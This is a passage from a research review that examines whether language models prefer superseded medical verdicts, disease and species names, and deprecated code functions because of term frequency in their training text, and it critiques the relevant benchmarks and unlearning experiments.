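| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 |

The last column comes from subtracting the scores. The paper prints differences of +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, which do not match its scores.

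Six of the eight models scored higher on the outdated verdicts, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The scores are too low to support this conclusion. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 on either set, and no model did much better than that on the changed questions. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers. With 512 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so only GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek-V3 are clearly above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

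A preference for one verdict could also produce differences of this size. "Not enough information" is the outdated verdict for 237 questions and the latest verdict for 160. A program that always gave this answer would score 21.1 on the outdated verdicts and 15.9 on the latest, so its knowledge would appear outdated. A program that always answered "supported" would score 15.3 and 20.1, and would appear up to date. Neither program uses any medical knowledge, but the range between their differences, −5.2 and +4.8, covers almost all of the range in the table. Only Llama's +7.4 is clearly outside the range between the two programs.

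Some of the wrong answers were not outdated either. One question was whether people with sickle cell disease in malarial areas benefit from routine preventive malaria drugs. The 2006 review found too little evidence, and the 2019 review supported the treatment. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted". Vladika and colleagues describe this answer as outdated, but it matches neither review's verdict. Elbadry and colleagues' scheme for office holders would have separated this kind of error from an outdated answer.

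Mistral gave a clearer example of an old answer. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, it answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review did support probiotics, but its 2023 update called for more trials. Vladika and colleagues read many of the models' explanations and report that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. These explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge than the scores, but a model can cite an old review to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

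### What the title counts show

To explain the results, Vladika and colleagues used infini-gram to count how often each review's title occurs in Dolma v1.7. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They suggest that older findings have had more time to spread across the web, so models encode them more strongly. The average score of five models on the full set of questions was also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training cutoffs in 2023 can explain low scores for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2017.

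The two declines are consistent with the frequency hypothesis, but they are differences between years rather than between individual questions, so anything else that changed over the same period could also have produced them. For example, recent reviews might address narrower questions. A better test would be to check, across the 512 changed questions, whether models give the outdated verdict more often when the older conclusion is more common in the corpus.

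Title counts can't provide that comparison, because they don't show how often the text repeats a conclusion. A news article may report that antibiotics prevent infections without naming the review, and a reference list includes the title but not the finding. If an update keeps the earlier review's title, both versions have the same count. *Dreaming Up Authors* also found that counts of academic titles vary greatly with the query's format.

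The title counts may also come from the wrong corpus. Vladika and colleagues describe Dolma v1.7 as OLMo 2's training text, but it is only a proxy for the model's main corpus, OLMo-mix-1124. The decline in title counts would probably appear in that corpus too, but the ratio between two versions of one review could differ, so researchers would need to repeat the search in OLMo 2's own data.

OLMo 2 is also the model whose training text is closest to the searched corpus, but its result is the opposite of what the frequency hypothesis predicts. It scored higher on the latest verdicts and gave the lowest share of outdated answers, 32.0%. This doesn't support the hypothesis, but all the scores are too close to guessing to refute it. Vladika and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 did better on the latest verdicts because its developers gave recent text more weight, but Meta has not published the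 exact make-up of Llama's training data.

PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral were trained further on medical papers, including the Cochrane abstracts. Both still scored slightly higher on the outdated verdicts, so training on the newer reviews did not make them clearly favor the latest conclusions.

### Current and historical guidelines

A second test appears to give the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used clinical guidelines, which medical societies revise every few years. They searched more than 23,000 papers for successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an older one, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know".

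All 14 models chose the current recommendation far more often than the old one:

| Model | Current recommendation | Old recommendation | Wrong alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% |

The remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable. GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions.

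Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation the right answer. Accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. In a related comparison, GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7% and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.4%.

These figures don't necessarily conflict with the Cochrane results, because the historical questions measure whether a model changes its answer when the year changes. A model that always gave the current recommendation would get every current question right and every historical question wrong, even if it could state the old recommendation when asked differently. The Cochrane questions gave no year, so they tested which conclusion a model gives by default.

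However, the two tests gave different results on whether models default to the current or the outdated answer. On the guideline questions, GPT-4o chose the current recommendation almost six times as often as the old one, and Qwen 2.5 7B two and a half times as often. On the changed Cochrane questions, both models scored slightly higher on the outdated verdicts. Since the same models took both tests, the difference must come largely from the tests. The guideline questions named the year of the current guideline and set out both recommendations in full, and either detail could have helped a model pick the current one. The Cochrane questions required a finer judgment, whether the evidence was sufficient, and the models were close to guessing.

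Models might mostly choose "MASLD" when a question lists both names and gives the year 2026, even if they usually write "NAFLD" in open-ended answers.

Guan and colleagues also suggest that frequency affects the results. The models' accuracy on current recommendations was gradually lower for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They think it plausible that newer recommendations appear less often in training text, while many other papers cite the older ones. They report no counts, although one of the models they tested, Olmo 3 7B, has public training data.

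The explanation also has to account for the models' preference for the current recommendation. Models that followed only the counts would have chosen the old recommendation if it were more common in the training text. The current one may have become more common by the training cutoff, or the year in the question may have outweighed the counts. Distinguishing these possibilities would require counting how often each recommendation in a pair appears in the training text.

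In another experiment, Guan and colleagues asked five models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with an old and a new statement according to the guideline in force that year. A correct model would accept the old statement until the revision and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the other three models in none. These percentages fit a sample of 55 cases, so GPT-5's 3.6% is probably two cases. The standard was also strict, since irregular answers in a few of the 27 years would make the whole case count as a failure.

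When a model accepted one statement in every year and rejected the other, it usually accepted the new one. GPT-4.1 accepted only the new statement in 21.8% of cases and only the old one in 5.5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were much closer, at 14.6% and 12.7%. If models treat names the same way, some will write the new name "MASLD" even when describing how doctors diagnosed a patient in 2015.

### Recognising a change and applying it

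A model may recognise that a recommendation has changed but fail to apply the change correctly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions drawn from Guan and colleagues' collection of guidelines. In the main test, the prompt included both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so the models didn't need to remember either. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the revision.

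| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was the strongest of the 14 models, but its gap between recognising a change and fully applying it was still 20.1 percentage points. Increasing Qwen3's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters improved both recognition and full application but reduced the gap by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

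GPT-5 both extracted the revisions from the guidelines and judged the answers, which is a possible weakness. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged Qwen3 4B's answers, the gap was almost the same, at 31.4 points compared with 32.3 under GPT-5. Two clinicians who assessed 300 answers found a gap of 40.3 points, though this sample deliberately oversampled certain kinds of cases. They considered 156 answers complete and 144 incomplete, and 61 of the incomplete answers were also clinically incorrect.

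Qwen3 4B fully applied the change in only 58.5% of its answers, but it kept outdated content in just 5.9%, so most of the failures were not due to old guidance persisting. Common faults included leaving out an important condition and getting the strength of a recommendation wrong. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to give the new evidence priority, outdated content fell to 4.3%, but the share of fully applied changes rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

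The frequency of the old recommendation in training text can explain few of these failures, because most of the incomplete answers did not repeat it. The results support the distinction between using a term and applying its criteria. By analogy, a prompt that explains the new definition of fatty liver disease might lead a model to write "MASLD" but overlook the limit on alcohol. Replacements are the kind of change most like the one for fatty liver disease. Qwen3 4B recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully applied only 41.1%, the lowest rate for any kind of change. Zeng and colleagues advise caution when comparing the 12 kinds, because the differences between them were not statistically significant overall.

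### Names of diseases

None of the studies covered here tests whether models write "NAFLD", "MAFLD" or "MASLD" when describing the same patient, or compares a model's answers with counts of these names in training text. The guideline and Cochrane studies measure knowledge of treatments, and a model can recommend the current treatment while using the disease's old name, or an outdated treatment while using the new name.

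The choice of name affects patients. *The importance of patient engagement in the multimodal treatment of MASLD* warns that newly diagnosed people will probably see documents that use NAFLD or MAFLD. It recommends that doctors teach the new name, MASLD, to people with an older NAFLD diagnosis so that they can find current information. A model's answer that gives both the old and new names would help both groups, but one that uses only "NAFLD" might lead a patient to older advice.

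These studies also don't test which psychiatric diagnosis models use, "Asperger's" or "autism spectrum disorder", for a person who would have met the old criteria for Asperger's. None of them provides counts for the two terms.

### Names of bacteria and fungi

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models claim to know bacterial species with how common the species' names are online. The researchers gave 22 models the names of 3,884 species and asked them to rate their knowledge of each as limited, moderate or extensive, or to say that they didn't recognise it. They measured how common a name was by the number of Google results for the exact name, which ranged from 118 million for *Escherichia coli* to four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. The rank correlation between the ratings and the number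 of results was 0.70 for GPT-4 but only 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini claimed extensive knowledge of 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

Münch and colleagues used search results, which are a poor substitute for counts in training text, and did not compare old and new names for the same species. But the models disagreed most about species that included *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, which had recently moved to its new genus from *Mycoplasma*. Münch and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the reclassification, which is plausible because a new name has few search results even when much has been written about the species under the old one. Asking the same models about *Mycoplasma arthritidis* would test this directly. If the models' ratings of their own knowledge followed the counts for each name, the ratings should be higher for the old name.

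A new name can also change what a model infers about a species. Taxonomists recently moved *Brucella cytisi* from the genus *Ochrobactrum* to *Brucella*, which includes dangerous pathogens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned it to biosafety level 3, which requires strict containment, although it is level 1 in the reference data. Münch and colleagues think the model was influenced by the species' relationship to dangerous *Brucella* species. The model received only the current name, so "Brucella" was probably the cue and may have caused the error.

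A model that rejects most made-up species names may also reject a real one that taxonomists have only just introduced. Münch and colleagues gave 57 models 200 made-up names and allowed them to answer that the species was unknown. GPT-5 nano gave that answer for 99.5% of the names, while Llama 3.2 3B claimed some knowledge of 92%. But GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 also failed to recognise about twice as many real species as other models did.

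An older bacterial name can remain legitimate, as *On validly published names, correct names, and changes in the nomenclature* confirms for species that taxonomists moved out of *Lactobacillus* and *Mycoplasma*. The responsible commission refused some researchers' request to reject *Metamycoplasma* and several related names. *List of Recommended Names for bacteria of medical importance*, from a committee that aims to limit disruptive name changes, objects to databases that always treat the newest valid name as correct. A model that writes "Mycoplasma arthritidis" may therefore be following an accepted classification. A study could leave out names on which the authorities disagree.

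None of the studies covered here tests models on old and new names for fungi, such as *Candida krusei* and *Pichia kudriavzevii*, or counts both names in training text. The closest result comes from a much broader test of species knowledge. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) asked five models to classify 21,955 named species, from kingdom down to family. The species came from the Red List, the main international list of species' extinction risk. The models chose correctly 94.9% of the time overall and 87.5% for the 224 fungi.

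This shows that models can usually classify a species when given the name the Red List accepts, but not whether they would use that name themselves, because the question supplied it. A model that knows nothing about a species may still be able to identify its family from the genus, which is the first half of the name. Uryu attributes the lower accuracy for fungi to a shortage of training text, but did not count any terms.

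### Tests that accept every name

Other tests of biological knowledge require a model to produce a name, but they deliberately accept synonyms, so their scores don't show which name it chose. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to identify organisms in photographs. They accepted synonyms listed by the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database, so "Felis concolor" counts as correct for a cougar, now *Puma concolor*. *MIRAGE* (2025), a test based on agricultural questions, collects current, historical and everyday names from six sources for the same reason.

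Accepting synonyms is fair when the aim is to test identification, because a model that writes "Felis concolor" has recognised the animal. But a single score that accepts synonyms doesn't show how often models use superseded names. Rayeed and colleagues calculate both a strict score, which accepts only the reference name, and a softer one that also accepts synonyms, so the difference is the share of answers that used a synonym. In an invented example, a model that scored 20% on the strict measure and 25% on the softer one would have used a synonym in a fifth of its correct identifications.

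Researchers could use such a test to check the frequency hypothesis directly by recording the exact name in each correct answer and counting both names in the model's training text. They would also need to check whether each synonym is a superseded name or one from a rival classification. Using photographs keeps both names out of the question, but models often fail to identify the species. Accuracy fell from 0.72 for the phylum, a very broad group, to 0.12 for the scientific name. The species that models do identify are probably common, so the results might not apply to rare ones.

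A reclassification can also affect the test. In 2022, GBIF moved Squamata, the group that includes lizards and snakes, from order to class. This left the order blank for these animals, so Rayeed and colleagues asked about seven ranks for reptiles instead of eight.

Most genes also have several names, an official symbol and a number of aliases. *GeneGPT* (2023) includes a task in which a model has to list a gene's aliases given part of its DNA sequence. The answer key for the 50 genes combines official names with aliases and accepts either, so the score doesn't show which name a model tends to use. GeneGPT also queries biomedical databases, so even the name it uses could come from a database entry rather than training text. None of the studies covered here counts old and new gene symbols in a corpus and compares the counts with the symbols a model uses.

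### Names of places

The only test of place names is a small check of translation programs. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the translation company Intento translated the sentence "Russia attacked Ukraine, Kyiv under siege" into Ukrainian and Russian, then had several programs translate it back into English. Only Google's program wrote "Kyiv" both times. Those from Amazon, ModernMT and PROMT wrote "Kyiv" when translating from Ukrainian and "Kiev" when translating from Russian. All the others wrote "Kiev" both times, more than two years after the Associated Press had switched to "Kyiv".

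Intento tested only one sentence and did not count either spelling in the programs' training text. Three programs switched spellings, even though the English sentence should have been the same in both cases. The city's name is spelled differently in Ukrainian and Russian, and each of the three programs apparently matched its English spelling to the one in the original. A single ratio of "Kyiv" to "Kiev" across all English text could not predict both answers. Explaining them by frequency would require separate counts of the English spellings in translations from Ukrainian and from Russian.

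## Deprecated and replacement function names in generated code

Program code provides the most direct measurements of how models choose between an old and a new name. A software library is a collection of functions that programmers can use instead of writing their own. When its maintainers replace a function, they usually deprecate the old one first, so it still works but the documentation advises against it and names a replacement. Several studies have checked which of the two functions language models write, but none counts the two names in a model's training text, so the role of frequency is still an inference.

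### Why software is a cleaner case

PyTorch, a machine learning library, has a function that finds the best approximate solution to a set of equations. Its maintainers deprecated the name `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021, with version 1.9. The documentation therefore settles which name is current and since which version, whereas specialists still disagree about some renamed fungi. Anyone can also search public code for the old and new names.

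These pairs are an imperfect test, however. Some differ in more than name, since a replacement may need different inputs from the old function. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) covers 830 pairs from 33 libraries. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library offers to programmers. The paper finds that an old call can keep working after the maintainers remove the function's definition, or fail before they do.

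### The test with 145 pairs

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement functions from the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries. They then searched public repositories for code that calls these functions and found 9,022 pieces with a deprecated function and 19,103 with a replacement, which gave them 28,125 prompts.

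Python lets programmers shorten function names. After the line `from torch.linalg import lstsq`, a program can call the function as `lstsq`, so a plain text search can't identify these calls reliably. Wang and colleagues therefore used software that parsed each file, read its import lines and worked out the full name behind each call. Where a call depended on a variable, the software looked for the line that created the variable. It probably missed some calls, but Wang and colleagues see no reason to think it missed more of one kind than the other.

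Each prompt consisted of the code above the call, and seven models wrote the next line. The same software then sorted the answers by whether they used the old function, its replacement or neither. Most used neither, so the last three columns of the table include only answers that used one of the two.

| Model | Answers with either function | Old function, outdated prompts | Old function, up-to-date prompts | Old function, all prompts |
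|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

GPT-3.5 used either the deprecated function or its replacement in 13.2% of its answers, and 37.4% of those answers used the deprecated one. The model therefore wrote a deprecated function in about 5% of all its answers.

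Results differed most between the two kinds of prompt. Models usually wrote the function that the programmer had used, because the code above the call often contains clues. In one example, the program checks that PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0 shortly before it calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang and colleagues compared the names of variables and functions in code with old calls and code with replacement calls, and found an average overlap of only 0.266, where 1 means identical sets.

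The overall rates depend heavily on the mixture of prompts. Outdated code supplied 32% of the prompts, and the models' overall rates were between 25% and 37%. A program that always copied the original programmer's choice would also score about 32%, regardless of its training text, so rates near 32% don't show that the models reproduced the proportions in public code. With equal numbers of outdated and up-to-date prompts, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%.

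Wang and colleagues also report that larger models use more deprecated functions. CodeGen's overall rate rose from 24.9% to 34.2% between its smallest and largest versions, but its rate on up-to-date prompts rose only from 9.0% to 11.1%. Much of the increase came from outdated prompts, possibly because larger models are better at continuing old code consistently.

### Did they measure frequency in the training text?

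Wang and colleagues infer that deprecated functions in the training data are one cause of the results. They explain that the training data of models such as CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 is private, so they use the number of calls in public repositories as a proxy. StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, an open collection of code, so they could have counted the calls directly for that model.

For the six open models, the study calculated how likely each function's full name was after every prompt. The old name was significantly more likely after outdated prompts, and the replacement was more likely after up-to-date ones. This confirms that the surrounding code influences the probabilities, but the analysis doesn't use counts of either name in training text.

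Their figures for each library allow a rough comparison. Each count ratio below is the number of calls to replacement functions divided by the number of calls to old ones. The context column shows how much the code around old calls overlaps with the code around replacement calls.

| Library | Old calls | Replacement calls | Count ratio | Context overlap | Rate of old functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
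| SciPy | 245 | 1,458 | 6.0 | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 567 | 2,988 | 5.3 | 0.056 | Under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 1,491 | 4,830 | 3.2 | 0.078 | Under 25% |
| seaborn | 904 | 1,329 | 1.5 | 0.054 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 4,726 | 6,406 | 1.4 | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 985 | 1,197 | 1.2 | 0.060 | Under 20% |
| pandas | 69 | 69 | 1.0 | 0.193 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 100 | 63 | 0.6 | 0.672 | 40–100% |

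The calls add up to 9,087 and 18,340, which differs slightly from the totals that Wang and colleagues report.

Models often used old functions in Transformers, the only library with more old calls than new ones, and rarely did in NumPy and TensorFlow, where new calls are much more common. SciPy and scikit-learn don't fit this pattern. Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence, because the counts and prompts came from the same code. A library with more old calls therefore has more outdated prompts, which automatically raises its rate of old function use if the library rates combine outdated and up-to-date prompts, as the overall rates do.

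Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between libraries to overlap in context. When programmers use the old function and its replacement in similar code, the prompt contains little that helps the model tell them apart. This explanation fits most of the libraries, with seaborn as the main exception. It is also compatible with the frequency hypothesis, since a model without contextual clues would have to rely on how common each name is overall. Testing this would require prompts without such clues and counts of each name in the training text.

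### Documentation that conflicts with memory

Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the models when they wrote an old function after an up-to-date prompt, by adding a comment that told the model to use the replacement and having it complete the line again. GPT-3.5 then used the replacement in 97.2% of cases, and the smallest CodeGen model did so in 25.7%. But GPT-3.5's new line matched the programmer's in only 20.5% of cases, even ignoring differences in the names of results.

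In a larger test of this kind, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes from library versions released after December 2023, later than the models' training cutoffs. Of these changes, 45 were deprecations or removals with a recommended replacement, 128 modified a function, and 97 added one. Each prompt described the change and asked for example code. A model "adopted" a change if its code at least attempted to use the updated function.

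For the 45 deprecations, the models adopted the replacement in an average of 59% of cases when they received only a short description, such as an instruction to use `numpy.histogram` instead of `scipy.histogram`. CodeLlama 13B adopted it for seven of the 45. Adding the replacement's documentation raised the average to 95%. When the prompt also asked the models to reason step by step and check their code, three of 495 answers failed to adopt the replacement properly, and two of those three used both functions.

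Some answers mixed the names of newly added functions with older ones. GPT-4o mini received the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, introduced in 2024, but called the older `numpy.unique` and named the result `unique_values`. Across all 270 changes, 195 answers failed to adopt the update even with documentation and self-checking. Of these, 42.1% ignored the update and 16.4% used only the old function.

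Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, the models adopted 87% of these changes, but only 58% of the code that adopted them ran successfully. A common failure was using the right function but ignoring a change to its parameters, the inputs it accepts. Similarly, with medical guidelines, models recognised a revision more often than they applied all of it.

Because these prompts told the models what to use, the results don't show which function the models would have written without that instruction. They do show that an old preference can persist even when the prompt contradicts it, although good documentation mostly overcomes that preference for deprecated functions. Ashik and colleagues also tested fairly old models because they needed an early training cutoff.

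### Making a model forget an old function

Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce particular material. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) applied it to the same 145 pairs, using three coding models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 65,596 pieces of code that call a replacement, sampled five completions for each, and kept a prompt only if at least one completion contained the old function. This left 81 pairs and, depending on the model, roughly 6% to 9% of the prompts.

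Liu and colleagues tested eight methods, of which Gradient Difference had the best balance. It trains a model away from completions that use the old function and reinforces other completions the model had produced for the same prompts. The table shows the results on prompts not used in this training.

| Model | Old function, before | Old function, after | Replacement, before | Replacement, after |
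|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 33.9% | 5.1% | 20.0% | 35.8% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 28.1% | 3.8% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 30.3% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 19.6% |

The starting rates are high because of how the prompts were selected. After training, the models used the old functions much less often, even in unfamiliar code, and their scores on HumanEval, a general programming test, changed by less than one percentage point. The preference for an old function is therefore not tied to particular prompts, and relatively light training can remove most of it.

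Making the old name less likely did not necessarily make the new one more likely. StarCoder2 hardly used the replacements more often than before. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder only against the old functions, its use of replacements fell from 20.0% to 4.0%. Programmers can often solve a problem with functions other than the old one and its replacement, so the probability can move to those. A model trained not to write "NAFLD" might similarly write "fatty liver" instead of "MASLD".

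Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were harder to unlearn. After unlearning, StarCoder2 still used them in 16.0% of completions, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder the rates were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text contained evidence of the earlier deprecations, such as declining use and examples of the replacements. This is plausible, but the group deprecated after the cutoff had only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. Rates also differed widely between libraries. For example, on prompts kept out of training, Qwen2.5-Coder still used old SciPy functions in 21.2% of completions and old TensorFlow functions in 2.4%. Liu and colleagues mention usage frequency as a possible influence on unlearning, but did not measure it.

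### Where the preference is stored

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a preference for an old function could be concentrated in a few of them. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, measured how important each layer was for each function. They then edited only the layers that mattered for one function, not those that mattered for all of them. This restriction improved the editing method's scores for preserving unrelated behaviour by 45.5% to 79.1%, which suggests that some knowledge of individual functions is concentrated in particular layers.

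Liu and colleagues later got less encouraging results when they used this restricted method on their own prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder's use of replacement names rose to 86.2%, but its HumanEval score fell from 51.8% to 4.3%. Evidently, either the edited layers contained much more than a preference between two names, or the edits affected the rest of the model.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. Most changes were in the later layers, but Gradient Difference removed most old functions with little change in any layer. Such comparisons show where training altered the model, which may not be where the preference was stored. The experiments show that further training can change the preference, but they don't show that frequency created it.

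### How the pairs could test the frequency hypothesis

No published study appears to have used counts from an open code corpus to predict how often a model writes deprecated functions. A researcher could do this with StarCoder2 and the 145 pairs, using software that resolves shortened names to count calls to both functions of each pair in The Stack v2. The counts should cover only the files StarCoder2 was trained on, and only pairs deprecated before September 2023, when the model's data ends.

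The test would also need new prompts, because the existing ones usually reveal which function the programmer chose. A new prompt could be a comment such as "solve a least-squares problem with PyTorch", followed by the start of a line of code that names neither function. The researcher could then enter the model's probabilities for `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq` in the regression on count ratios. Each probability must cover the whole name, because many other functions also begin with `torch.linalg`.

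The 145 pairs are not independent. TensorFlow supplies 57 of them and Transformers 29, and functions from one library often change for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also split each old function with several replacements into several pairs, which need to stay together in the analysis. Predicting the results for a library left out of the regression would be a better test than predicting individual pairs.

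### From functions to diagnoses

Context probably affects the choice of scientific terms too. A model that continues old code with an old function may also continue a case report written in the vocabulary of 2010 with a disease name from that period. A study of disease names therefore needs to control the style and apparent date of its prompts, even if they contain neither the old name nor the new one.

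Version numbers have no close equivalent in medicine. If a project uses PyTorch 1.8, `torch.lstsq` is the appropriate function, because it was deprecated in version 1.9. A medical text's date isn't enough to determine which term is appropriate, because a new text about an older trial can still correctly use the old term.

Code can also stop working when maintainers remove a function it calls, which gives programmers a strong reason to update it. Even so, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers eventually update only 22% of outdated calls. An article that uses an old diagnosis remains readable, so its author has even less reason to revise it. Old diagnoses might stay common in training text for longer than old functions, and a model that uses the more frequent term would take longer to switch.

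Researchers can test whether code is correct by running it, which they can't do with diagnoses, but this doesn't measure the choice of name well. A deprecated function usually still runs until it is removed, and a program with the right function can fail for other reasons. In the tests by Ashik and colleagues, 47.9% of the programs that adopted an update but did not run failed because of errors unrelated to the update.

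## Training experiments on repetition, order and recency weighting

Researchers can test whether frequency causes a model to prefer a term by controlling the training text. Comparing term counts with the model's answers can't show this, because common and rare terms also differ in other ways. Kandpal and colleagues deleted facts from the training text, and other researchers have varied how often text is repeated, the order it appears in or the years it comes from. None of the experiments covered here trained a model on an old and a new name for the same thing at known ratios, so applying their results to superseded terms is an inference.

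### Inserting invented facts during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued training partly trained copies of OLMo on OLMo's own data. At set points they replaced a little of that data with passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, that could not have been in the earlier training data. A passage appeared once in one condition and ten times in the others, either word for word or paraphrased, with 100 training steps (adjustments of the model's internal numbers) between appearances.

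After every step, they measured the log probability of a phrase that completed a test sentence. For example, a sentence about political reform on Mars ended with "under Zorgon's leadership". Some of the 1,800 test sentences repeated the passage exactly, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its statements.

The probability rose soon after each appearance and then fell until the next one, but part of each gain remained, so the gains added up. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more per appearance than the one with 1 billion. The stage of training made no clear difference, as a copy that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained about as much from a passage as one that had processed 170 billion. If this also holds for names, a late mention of "Kyiv" has no greater immediate effect than an early one, but its effect has less time to fade by the end of training.

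The share of the gain that remained fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁),

where R is the share remaining, t is the number of steps since the peak that followed the last appearance, and a was between 0.14 and 0.26 for the larger model. Each doubling of the time therefore removes about the same share. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although a straight line of this kind is a logarithmic decline. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains at first than paraphrases did, but also mostly faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the two conditions had reached a similar level.

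If two mentions of a fact are far enough apart, the model forgets everything it gained from the first before it reaches the second. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models fail to learn rare facts, however long they train. They estimated the longest gap that still allows learning by extrapolating from the fitted lines. Cutting the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes per step) from 2,048 to 128 made this estimated gap dozens of times shorter.

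A fungus name with 300 mentions in OLMo 2's main corpus would appear about once every 15 billion tokens. The model may not learn a name that appears so rarely, even if the older name has only 100 mentions, a third as many.

Unlike the invented facts, which had no alternatives, two names for one city can fill the same place in a sentence. Developers usually mix old and new text during pretraining, so the model's memory of both names fades and recovers throughout, and neither name gains much from the order. Order should favour the current name only if newer text is concentrated near the end of training.

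### Conflicting statements at known ratios

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes the closest experiment to a contest between two terms, in which small models were trained on mathematics problems with either correct answers or answers from a false but consistent system. The models preferred the false answers in 72% of test pairs when the false system supplied 60% of the training answers, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. They showed almost no preference for correct answers over consistently false ones in the standard setup, so frequency seems to have determined which answers they preferred.

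These percentages can't be used to estimate the slope b in the regression on count ratios, because they show only which answer was more likely, not by how much. Mathematical systems also have rules that carry over from one problem to the next, whereas learning that *Candida krusei* is now *Pichia kudriavzevii* doesn't give a model a rule for working out the new name of another yeast.

The kind of text a statement appears in may also affect how likely a model is to repeat it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote biographies that disagreed about their birthplaces, universities and other details. They then trained Llama 2 7B further on equal numbers of biographies in two styles and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. This was the newspaper version rather than the novel version in 63.9% of cases, and the correctly spelled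 version rather than the misspelled one in 59.5%. The result for newspapers and novels was almost the same when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel. If pretraining works similarly, models could use current terms that appear mainly in journals and official documents more often than the terms' counts alone would predict.

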